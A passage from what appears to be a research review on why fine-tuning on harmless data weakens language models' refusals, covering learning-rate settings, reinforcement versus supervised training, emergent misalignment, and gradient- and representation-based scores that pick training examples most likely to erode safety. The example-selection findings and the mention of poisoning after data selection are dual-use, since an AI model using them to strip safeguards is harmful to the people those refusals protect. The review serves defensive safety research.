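| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
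| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's score didn't rise after LoRA training on summaries or maths. They also estimated how far each change from training lay in the directions where safety has the greatest curvature. This estimate mostly separated the more dangerous datasets from the safer ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA.

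The curvature itself may change during training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that safety training had reduced the sharpest curvature of the safety loss about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Models that had answered almost no harmful requests now answered up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%. If H grows this way, later steps do more damage than the worked example implies.

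The rise in curvature could also be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues calculated the curvature from the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. This gradient is small when the model is almost certain to refuse, and it grows as refusals become less certain, whatever the reason.

Other parts of their study support the idea that fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them. Inside the tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew more. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights. The damage was similar whether the training examples were chosen at random or because their gradients conflicted with safety a lot or a little. This suggests that the first term of the formula, −η(s · g), isn't the main cause.

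### Smaller steps and more passes

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the damage comes from poor training settings and is not inherent to learning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly and Alpaca instructions with different learning rates and batch sizes. They also tried accumulating gradients over several batches before each step, which works like a larger batch. When a setting slowed learning, they added passes through the data to compensate.

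The table compares ordinary training, training with the best settings found, and training with a moving average of the weights. The unsafe rate is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The task score, from 1 to 10, comes from MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to general instructions.

| Training data | Method | Unsafe rate | Task score |
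|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary training | 16.0 | 4.46 |
| | Best settings | 4.6 | 4.89 |
| | Moving average | 2.7 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary training | 18.5 | 4.98 |
| | Best settings | 8.1 | 4.67 |
| | Moving average | 3.1 | 5.38 |

On Dolly, better settings cut the unsafe rate by more than two-thirds and slightly raised the task score. On Alpaca, the task score fell a little. These results are strong evidence that a given amount of learning does not weaken refusals by a fixed amount. They also fit the argument about noise, since smaller steps and larger batches both reduce noise. The slower settings made more passes over the same examples, so the model learned less each time it saw an example.

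Some of the improvement may have come from refusing more in general. After training on Dolly with the best settings, Llama's score on complicated harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 74.8. A 3B Qwen model's unsafe rate dropped from 63.5% to 13.3%, but its score on harmless prompts also dropped, from 88.6 to 80.0. The moving average avoided most of this drop, with scores of 80.0 for Llama and 87.6 for Qwen. The safety measure is also crude, because it counts a harmful answer as safe if it contains an apology and counts nonsense without one as unsafe.

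The moving average blends the weights from successive steps. If wₜ are the weights after step t, the average is

w̄ₜ = μw̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)wₜ

With μ = 0.25, each new average is one-quarter the previous average and three-quarters the current weights. With μ = 0.4, the unsafe rate on Dolly fell to zero, but the task score also fell, to 3.29. Updating the average only every tenth step left the unsafe rate at 12.7%.

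Kim and colleagues say averaging helps because it preserves the original model's weights, but the formula makes this hard to believe. After t steps, the original weights' share of the average is μᵗ. With μ = 0.25, that is about one in a million after ten steps. Averaging smooths out noise from the last few steps, but such a large drop in unsafe answers probably depends on some training detail that isn't in the formula.

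They also found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to give more unsafe answers. Adding random noise to the weights could remove refusals while general performance declined only slowly. When Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes as large as their fine-tuning update, the flagged rate barely moved. Removing refusals this way therefore probably takes more noise than that, at least for Tiny Aya.

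### KL divergence and forgetting

A model can learn a task through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model therefore learns from answers it could already produce.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained a 3B Qwen model on the same prompts with each method, using dozens of settings, and compared models that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses in older abilities.

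The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the tuned model π on prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Suppose the original model chooses equally between two correct answers. If tuning changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence from the original model is 0.51. At 99% and 1%, it is 1.61, though the model is no more accurate. Supervised training can push a model towards one correct answer in this way, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer and so is less likely to shift probability between them.

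Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with a small network trained to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many sets of labels were equally correct. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. When they chose the correct labels that required the least divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers the network learns, which supervised training can also use.

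In the language models, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. But the tests of older abilities covered knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions, so the result doesn't show that KL divergence predicts lost refusals.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. Their tests of forgetting included two safety datasets. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. A Qwen model tuned on general knowledge lost 14 points on other tasks with a divergence of 3.0. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, the same model lost only 0.9 points, although its divergence was 34.9.

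These numbers come from different tasks, and divergence tends to be far larger on some tasks than others. KL divergence may therefore work better for comparing methods on one task than for comparing tasks. Even on one task it isn't fully reliable, because supervised training on another model's answers sometimes produced more divergence but less forgetting than training on the model's own answers.

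Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on safety in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained models of up to 32B parameters to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data (one or two) and whether they used LoRA. The more a model's outputs diverged from those it gave before fine-tuning, the lower it scored on safety. Larger models lost less safety. Helpfulness also fell, and had nearly collapsed at a divergence of about 0.3 per word or word fragment, so beyond that point the loss of safety may be part of general damage to the model.

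### More learning with less forgetting

Chen and colleagues also found evidence that learning more from the same data doesn't have to cause more forgetting. Their training sets had 13,000 prompts for instruction following, 12,000 for general knowledge and 10,000 for arithmetic puzzles. The supervised models learned from correct answers generated by a larger Llama model. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, including the two safety datasets. A negative loss is an improvement.

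| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

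In three of the six comparisons, reinforcement learning achieved the larger gain and still forgot far less, so a method that learns more per example doesn't always forget more. However, the data weren't perfectly matched, because reinforcement learning used five new answers per prompt, while the supervised data left out incorrect answers. The average forgetting also combines safety with other abilities, so it doesn't show how many refusals either method lost.

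The source of the answers mattered most. When the researchers had a model write new answers at the start of each pass and then trained it on the correct ones with supervised training, it learned the task with little forgetting. Answers written only once, before training began, weren't enough. Fraser and colleagues had found that training on a model's own answers greatly reduced the damage to refusals, but their model was learning from general instructions, which may require less change to the model than puzzles do.

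Chen and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues about small learning rates. In their supervised runs, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ caused less forgetting than 10⁻⁴ but didn't reach the same task score, even with ten passes instead of two. The tasks may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues tested general instruction following, which chat models can already do, while Chen and colleagues tested tasks on which the models still had a lot to learn. Small learning rates seem to help avoid unnecessary damage, but they may not be enough for a demanding task.

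### What reinforcement learning did to refusals

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested refusals directly. They report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 points on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. Combining their five sets of harmful requests, 1,418 in all, gives these rates in per cent:

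| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| | Supervised, maths (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| | Supervised, maths (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| | Reinforcement, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement, maths | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, maths (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 |
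| | Reinforcement, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests to begin with. The other four reinforcement-trained models all became slightly less safe. The 4-point rise in the 32B model is larger than chance would usually produce. Reinforcement learning preserved most but not all refusals in these tests, and far more than supervised fine-tuning did.

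The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method. Cho and colleagues used supervised models that other developers had trained, so they controlled neither the content nor the amount of the training data. OpenThinker and s1.1 are both supervised models built on the same original model, yet they differ by 19 points, so something besides the method must matter a great deal.

In their theory, reinforcement learning makes successful kinds of answer more likely, so the overall share of safe answers stays the same if success has no statistical connection with safety. That condition may roughly hold for maths problems, but a model rewarded for finding software vulnerabilities, for example, could learn something closer to complying with harmful requests.

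### How early the damage appears

If a model learns its task before it loses its safety, developers can stop training between those two points. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for such a stopping point in emergent misalignment. This happens when training on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code. For the open models, they saved a version every few training steps and had each version complete sentences about subjects such as power, violence and deception.

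Only 2 of the 12 open models became consistently misaligned. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last version without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average. In five of those runs, stopping training at that version preserved at least 90% of the task gain. OpenAI's service does not give access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

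The results were much worse when the training data was reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after 39% of the learning on average, and stopping early enough to avoid it always lost more than 10% of the task gain. When a task teaches something close to the unwanted behaviour, a model may be unable to learn the task without the behaviour.

These experiments used harmful training data, so the results don't carry over directly to harmless data. Schreiber and Goldstein measured misalignment by comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. That comparison subtracts any damage from fine-tuning on harmless code, which is the damage at issue here. They also tested what models said without a harmful request, not whether models refused harmful requests.

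In experiments with harmless data, refusals often weakened early. Most of the change in Hawkins and colleagues' models came in the first pass through the data, and in Nikkumbh and colleagues' Korean tests, refusals weakened most when the training time was halved. Early stopping is worth trying, but developers need to test refusals at several points in training because the damage can come early.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

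Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety intrinsic to fine-tuning, while Kim and colleagues call much of it avoidable. These claims are partly compatible, because fine-tuning could always cause some loss while the amount depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the source of the answers. There is strong evidence that the amount varies, since models with similar task scores had very different unsafe rates. The evidence that some loss is unavoidable is weaker, because it depends on a condition that nobody has measured in these models.

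Guo and colleagues found that LoRA and a training method that avoids sharp curvature protected refusals after small amounts of fine-tuning, but less so as the amount of data grew. A method that looks safe after 100 examples could therefore lose much of its advantage after thousands.

None of the main comparisons measured data efficiency itself. They held different things equal:

| Study | Training data compared | Task performance | Safety test |
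|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same examples, sometimes more passes | Roughly equal | Harmful requests |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Same prompts | Equal | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Same sets of 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, filtered for supervised training | Measured, not equal | Part of an average |
| Cho and colleagues | Different datasets | Not equal | Harmful requests |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Same 5,400 examples at different stages | Measured at each stage | Misaligned sentence completions |

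Other studies track safety but don't track task performance closely enough to fill this gap. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) extended some LoRA runs on 1,000 examples from 300 to 1,000 steps, but it focuses on safety and makes no general claim about task performance.

All these comparisons used English tests, so they don't show whether a method that protects refusals in English also protects them in other languages. In the formula, s and H depend on the language of the harmful request. If s · g were zero for both English and Korean requests, but gᵀHg were 2 for English and 6 for Korean, a step of 0.4 would raise the safety loss by 0.16 in English and 0.48 in Korean. Two methods that move the weights in different directions could reach the same task score and damage refusals equally in English but by very different amounts in Korean.

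## Which training examples do the most damage

Developers can also make fine-tuning more data-efficient by choosing better examples. If a few hundred well-chosen examples teach a task almost as well as tens of thousands, a developer saves most of the cost. But harmless examples differ greatly in how much they weaken a model's refusals, and a small selection can weaken them more than the whole dataset it came from.

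### How to score an example

An influence score estimates how training on one example would change a model's behaviour on other inputs. The usual score is g(z) · g_target, the same dot product that explains transfer between languages, where g(z) is the gradient for example z and g_target is the gradient for a chosen target. A high score marks an example that should help with maths if the target is a maths test, or make harmful answers more likely if the target is a set of answers to harmful requests. The example can have a high score for harmful answers even if it is about cooking.

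He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, compared each example with two reference sets:

risk(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g_harm is the average gradient for harmful requests with compliant answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with refusals. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as their topics, and leaves the difference between answering and refusing. Without g_safe, the ranking failed, and on Alpaca the 100 lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the 100 highest-ranked.

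Another score takes less compute because it uses the model's internal representations instead of gradients. It measures how similar the hidden state at the end of an example's answer is to the hidden states of harmful examples. However, two examples with similar representations don't necessarily change the weights in similar ways. On a set of school maths problems, the ranking was backwards. Training on the 100 examples it rated most dangerous led to 18.3% harmful compliance, compared with 47.3% for the 100 it rated safest.

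### A hundred harmless examples

In 2024, He and colleagues used these scores to select 100 harmless examples from Alpaca and 100 from Dolly, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each selection. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of their 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage it complied with afterwards, averaged over five runs. An answer counts as compliance only if GPT-3.5 gave it the highest harmfulness score.

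| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 examples selected by representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 examples selected by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The two Alpaca selections did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which led to 65.8% compliance. Both also did more damage than the whole dataset, though that comparison isn't exact. The model made one pass through the whole dataset in large batches and five passes through each 100-example selection in small batches, and small batches tend to weaken safety more.

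Many of the selected examples were maths problems or had answers in the form of lists. The format itself seems to matter. When the researchers rewrote the answers to random Alpaca examples as lists, compliance after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that training on such answers changes how the model begins its own, since a list starts with content straight away and the first few words of an answer largely determine whether it becomes a refusal.

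The Alpaca examples selected by representation also did more damage than random ones to two models not used to select them. Compliance in Llama-3-8B was 57.0% with the selected examples and 25.9% with random ones. In Gemma-7B, it was 49.3% and 34.2%. These are all early models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### From helpful answers to harmful compliance

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later looked for the cause inside the model, comparing Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The tuned model's representations of harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separate, so it could apparently still tell them apart. Its hidden states shifted most along a compliance direction, v, which points from their average during refusals to their average during harmful answers. Fine-tuning had apparently made the model more inclined to answer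 requests in general.

DataShield, their filtering method, scores an example by how far its answer lies along this direction compared with the answer the model would have given:

shift(z) = (h_wanted − h_own) · v

Here h_wanted and h_own are the average hidden states for the two answers. An answer the model would have given anyway scores zero. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers weakened its refusals far less.

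Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores and, separately, on the 1,000 with the lowest. They also tuned models on 10,000 random examples, with and without the riskiest 20%. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard flagged on DirectHarm4, one of their three tests.

| Model | Data | Untuned | 1,000 random | 1,000 highest-risk | 1,000 lowest-risk | 10,000 random | Same 10,000 without riskiest 20% |
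|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.8 | 36.8 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| | Dolly | 12.8 | 37.0 | 91.0 | 2.0 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.0 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 0.8 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| | Dolly | 11.0 | 21.5 | 84.8 | 3.3 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.5 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
| | Dolly | 9.5 | 26.8 | 83.5 | 10.2 | 78.5 | 51.3 |

The high-risk and low-risk runs use the same number of examples, yet their flagged rates differ by 45 to 89 points. The choice of examples can matter far more than their number. In five of the six cases, tuning on the low-risk examples lowered the model's flagged rate.

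Filtering a larger dataset helped less. Without the riskiest 20% of examples, the models tuned on Dolly still had flagged rates between 47% and 60%, so the damage doesn't come only from a few bad examples. The unfiltered results for Qwen on Dolly may be wrong. They match the results listed for a different filter on Llama-3-8B on all three tests, which looks like a copying error.

Some of the low scores may reflect the kind of answers in the training data rather than better judgement about harm. The lowest-risk Dolly examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied text, with short answers. The highest-risk ones were mostly brainstorming and open questions, with longer answers. A model trained on short factual answers might refuse more harmless requests, or answer harmful ones too briefly to be useful. The paper reports neither over-refusal nor task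 scores, so its results don't rule this out. At least one high-risk example, a question about how to trick a parent into believing that the writer is ill, was also not entirely harmless.

### How well the scores predict damage

A filter needs a score that works across the whole dataset, not just at the two ends. To test this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, divided the ranked examples into five bands, from highest to lowest risk, and tuned a separate model on 1,000 examples from each. If a score works, each band should do less damage than the one above it. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for Qwen3-8B tuned on Dolly. LARF, a 2025 method, compares representations at a single layer.

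| Score | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, gradient | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| He and colleagues, representation | 9.6 | 16.4 | 52.2 | 27.6 | 25.6 |
| LARF | 84.2 | 70.9 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

Under both 2024 scores, the examples rated riskiest did the least damage. Across three models and two datasets, five earlier scores put the risk bands in the right order in 2 of 30 cases, while the new score did so in 10 of 12. Wang and colleagues also ranked examples with an 8B Qwen model and used the ranking to tune a 32B one. Harmful answers fell steadily from 28.9% with the highest-risk band to 2.0% with the lowest.

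Their score compares the update from an example with the total weight change in two finished training runs, one that made a model safer and one that made it less safe. The score of He and colleagues uses only gradients at the start of training. This difference may help explain an apparent contradiction with Guo and colleagues, who found that examples whose gradients conflicted with safety did about as much damage as random ones. The direction of training changes as the model's weights change, so selection can matter a great deal even if the first gradient poorly predicts which examples are dangerous.

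### Tracing damage through a million examples

Calculating and storing a full gradient for every example is impractical for large datasets. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the computation and storage needed by using gradients from only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model and compressing them heavily. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open collection of fine-tuning data, in about an hour on eight high-end chips.

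The first experiment tested whether gradients could connect training data to a harmful effect that isn't visible in the data's content, using two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. About 86.5% of the time, a random insecure example resembled the Mistral model's harmful answers more than a random secure example did. For the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

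They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that most resembled a reference set of 43,469 unsafe answers and trained four models on the rest. The table shows the percentage success rate, averaged over three training runs, of a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 20% removed by the new score |
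|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%, which is a relative figure for the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The success rate of a second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns, fell by only 3 to 7 points. Both tests measure resistance to deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often the models answer plain harmful requests.

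The judge, which assessed the content of each example, hardly helped the three smaller models. This supports the view that dangerous examples often look harmless. The removed examples contained failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems more often than the remaining ones did. The researchers rightly call these patterns suggestive, since they didn't train models with only one kind of example removed.

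The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets made for safety training, including some plain refusals, probably because it used only unsafe answers as a reference. A refusal to help with a crime shares its topic with an unsafe answer, and the new score has no second reference set to cancel that similarity.

It also removed English examples at 1.46 times the average rate in one multilingual subset and 1.73 times the average rate in another. Reddy and colleagues note that this contrasts with reports that fine-tuning in other languages weakens safety, and suggest that Tulu 3 may be unusually clean. Another possible reason is that English examples resemble the unsafe reference answers partly because both are in English. The removal rates are therefore weak evidence that English data is more dangerous.

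### Filtering in many languages

A filter for multilingual data has to detect risk in every language. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a filter can rely on a single layer of the model to do this. They strengthened and weakened each layer in turn and counted the model's safe responses to harmful requests in each case. A bigger difference between the two counts means the layer matters more for safety.

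They did this in 18 languages, including English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Hindi, Arabic and ten other European languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 mattered in many of these languages. Layers 12 to 14 stood out in Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 in Dutch. Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had a similar mix of shared and language-specific layers. This fits the evidence that a model's refusal mechanism is only partly the same across languages.

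Their filter, MMSafe, measures at each chosen layer whether an example is closer to a set of unsafe answers or a set of safe ones. It then adds the shared layer's score to the average score of the layers specific to the example's language. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on the 20% of examples with the lowest scores and tested them in 16 languages. The table shows the number of harmful answers they gave as a percentage of the number they gave when tuned on a random 20% of examples, averaged over two training datasets and three safety tests.

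| Model | LARF (one layer) | MMSafe (several layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.9 | 41.1 |

On average, MMSafe led to 61% fewer harmful answers than random selection. LARF led to 55% fewer, so most of the benefit came from filtering itself. The additional layers helped the Qwen models most and made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B.

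The average also combines very different results from the two datasets. MMSafe reduced harmful answers by 39% on Aya, a general collection of instructions in 65 languages, and by 82% on the safe part of a dataset made for training guards. The second dataset may contain many refusals, which a safety filter would naturally select. The Aya figure is probably a better guide for a company with ordinary customer data.

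Tuning on the selected data did little harm to the abilities Li and colleagues tested. Scores in mathematics and programming were at most 1.1 points below those of the untuned models, and scores on two multilingual tests of language understanding rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points after tuning on the Aya selection. A random 20% of Aya might have raised those scores further, but the researchers give no task scores for models tuned on random data, so their results don't show how much the filter limited learning.

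### Similarity to the safety-training data

Risk also depends on how the model learned to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that refusals are fragile when the later fine-tuning data resembles the data used for safety training. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers themselves trained pretrained Llama 2 models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To teach refusals, they used the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later data, the 5,000 least similar, a random 5,000, or the full set of about 7,700.

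They then fine-tuned each model on harmless data, either Alpaca or summaries of chat conversations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers afterwards.

| Model | Later data | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| | Chat summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
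| | Chat summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

In all four cases, the models whose safety data least resembled the fine-tuning data stayed safer than those whose safety data resembled it most. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when safety training covers a narrow range of examples, later training on the same range undoes the model's refusals more easily. A fine-tuning service could therefore use this similarity to help predict which of its models a customer's data would damage least.

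Similarity is a modest predictor, though. The largest gap, 10.3 points, is in the 13B model, where the groups already differed by about 6 points before the harmless fine-tuning. The other gaps are 3 to 5 points. When the experiment used only 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worse on Alpaca than the most similar selection for both model sizes. The amount of safety data mattered more. The full set improved on the least similar 5,000 examples by 6 to 17 points.

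Similarity of language also seems to affect safety differently from similarity of content. Hawkins and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-1B, English examples raised compliance in English much less than the same examples in Portuguese or Hindi did. If language worked the same way as content, English data should do the most damage to models whose safety training was mainly in English.

### Does selecting for usefulness select for harm?

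The dot product of a training example's gradient with a reference direction can measure either usefulness or risk, so the overlap between the two scores depends on the directions used. If the gradients were spread evenly over all directions, the correlation between the scores would equal the cosine of the angle between the two reference directions. With a cosine of 0.5, examples selected for usefulness that averaged two standard deviations above the mean on that score would average about one above the mean in risk. Selecting for usefulness wouldn't change the average risk if the cosine were zero.

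The overlap between risky and useful examples should therefore depend on the task. A general assistant has to answer open questions directly and at length, and DataShield ranked examples of such answers as the riskiest. Filtering them out may remove what the assistant most needs to learn. A system that only sorts documents or extracts names can learn from the kinds of examples DataShield ranked as safest.

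In the most direct test so far, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 school maths problems, then measured its maths accuracy and how often it complied with harmful requests, both as percentages.

| Training examples | Maths accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| 100 random | 21.0 | 41.0 |
| 100 highest-risk | 21.0 | 53.4 |
| 100 lowest-risk | 19.2 | 19.4 |

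The highest-risk examples were no more useful than random ones, which counts against a strong link between risk and usefulness. He and colleagues also describe all three tuned models as similarly accurate. But compared with the untuned model, the low-risk examples added 0.8 points and the others 2.6, so the low-risk examples may have preserved refusals partly because they taught less maths. With only five runs, the difference could also be chance.

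The much larger experiment by Reddy and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. Removing the riskiest 20% of Tulu 3 left most ability scores and the rate of refusing harmless requests about the same, but removing a random 20% also left most ability scores about the same. Removing a fifth of nearly a million examples apparently has little effect on ability, whether or not those examples were especially useful. A stronger test would train models on small subsets chosen only for usefulness, then compare their refusals with those of models that reached the same task score on random data.

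It may also be possible to separate the useful parts of a single example from the risky ones. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) filters individual tokens, using one reference model trained to be unsafe and another trained for the task, and reports better safety and task performance than filtering whole examples. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that data selection causes hidden losses of safety. *High-quality Data do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that examples that pass filters for general quality can still weaken a model's refusals.

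## Adapting models to medicine, mathematics and general instructions

Companies often fine-tune a model for one subject, such as medicine or law. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whatever their subject. It can also weaken domain safety, which is safe behaviour within that subject, such as not giving a patient dangerous advice.

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models adapted to medicine, law, finance, mathematics, reasoning or general instructions. Five report no tests in languages other than English, and the sixth, on reasoning, tested mainly in English.

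### General refusals and domain safety

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other developers had fine-tuned on medical data. It refused all 100 general harmful requests but failed to refuse 28.8% of harmful medical ones. Versions tuned on law and finance also refused every general request but failed to refuse 17.0% of harmful legal requests and 8.5% of harmful financial ones, respectively. A developer who ran only the general test would have concluded that all three were safe. The comparison doesn't include the original Llama model, which may already have failed to refuse some harmful medical requests, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of these failures.

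Domain safety also matters when the request is harmless. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online consultation service. A patient who had begun root canal treatment 36 hours earlier had pain and a swollen neck, and asked whether it was safe to fly and go diving. The doctor said there was no need to postpone the trip and gave doses for an antibiotic and two painkillers, without examining the patient or asking about allergies.

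A model can learn to give dangerous advice directly from such answers, whereas the loss of general refusals is a side effect of training. Shi and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rate the whole collection, and it rated only 28% of the answers as relatively safe. Fine-tuning on this data is therefore not strictly benign, even though it comes from ordinary consultations.

### Medicine, law and finance in small models

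Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, measured general refusals in three small models after tuning them on medicine, law or finance. The medical data contained 9,502 exam and research questions, and the legal and financial data contained 15,000 examples each. Each run made three passes through the data and used the same LoRA scaling ratio and learning rate as Nikkumbh and colleagues.

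The table shows the percentage of 200 harmful requests that each model didn't refuse, averaged over three seeds. It also gives scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models choose true answers over common misconceptions.

| Model | Measure | Untuned | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Not refused | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| | TruthfulQA | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
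| Llama 3.2 1B | Not refused | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
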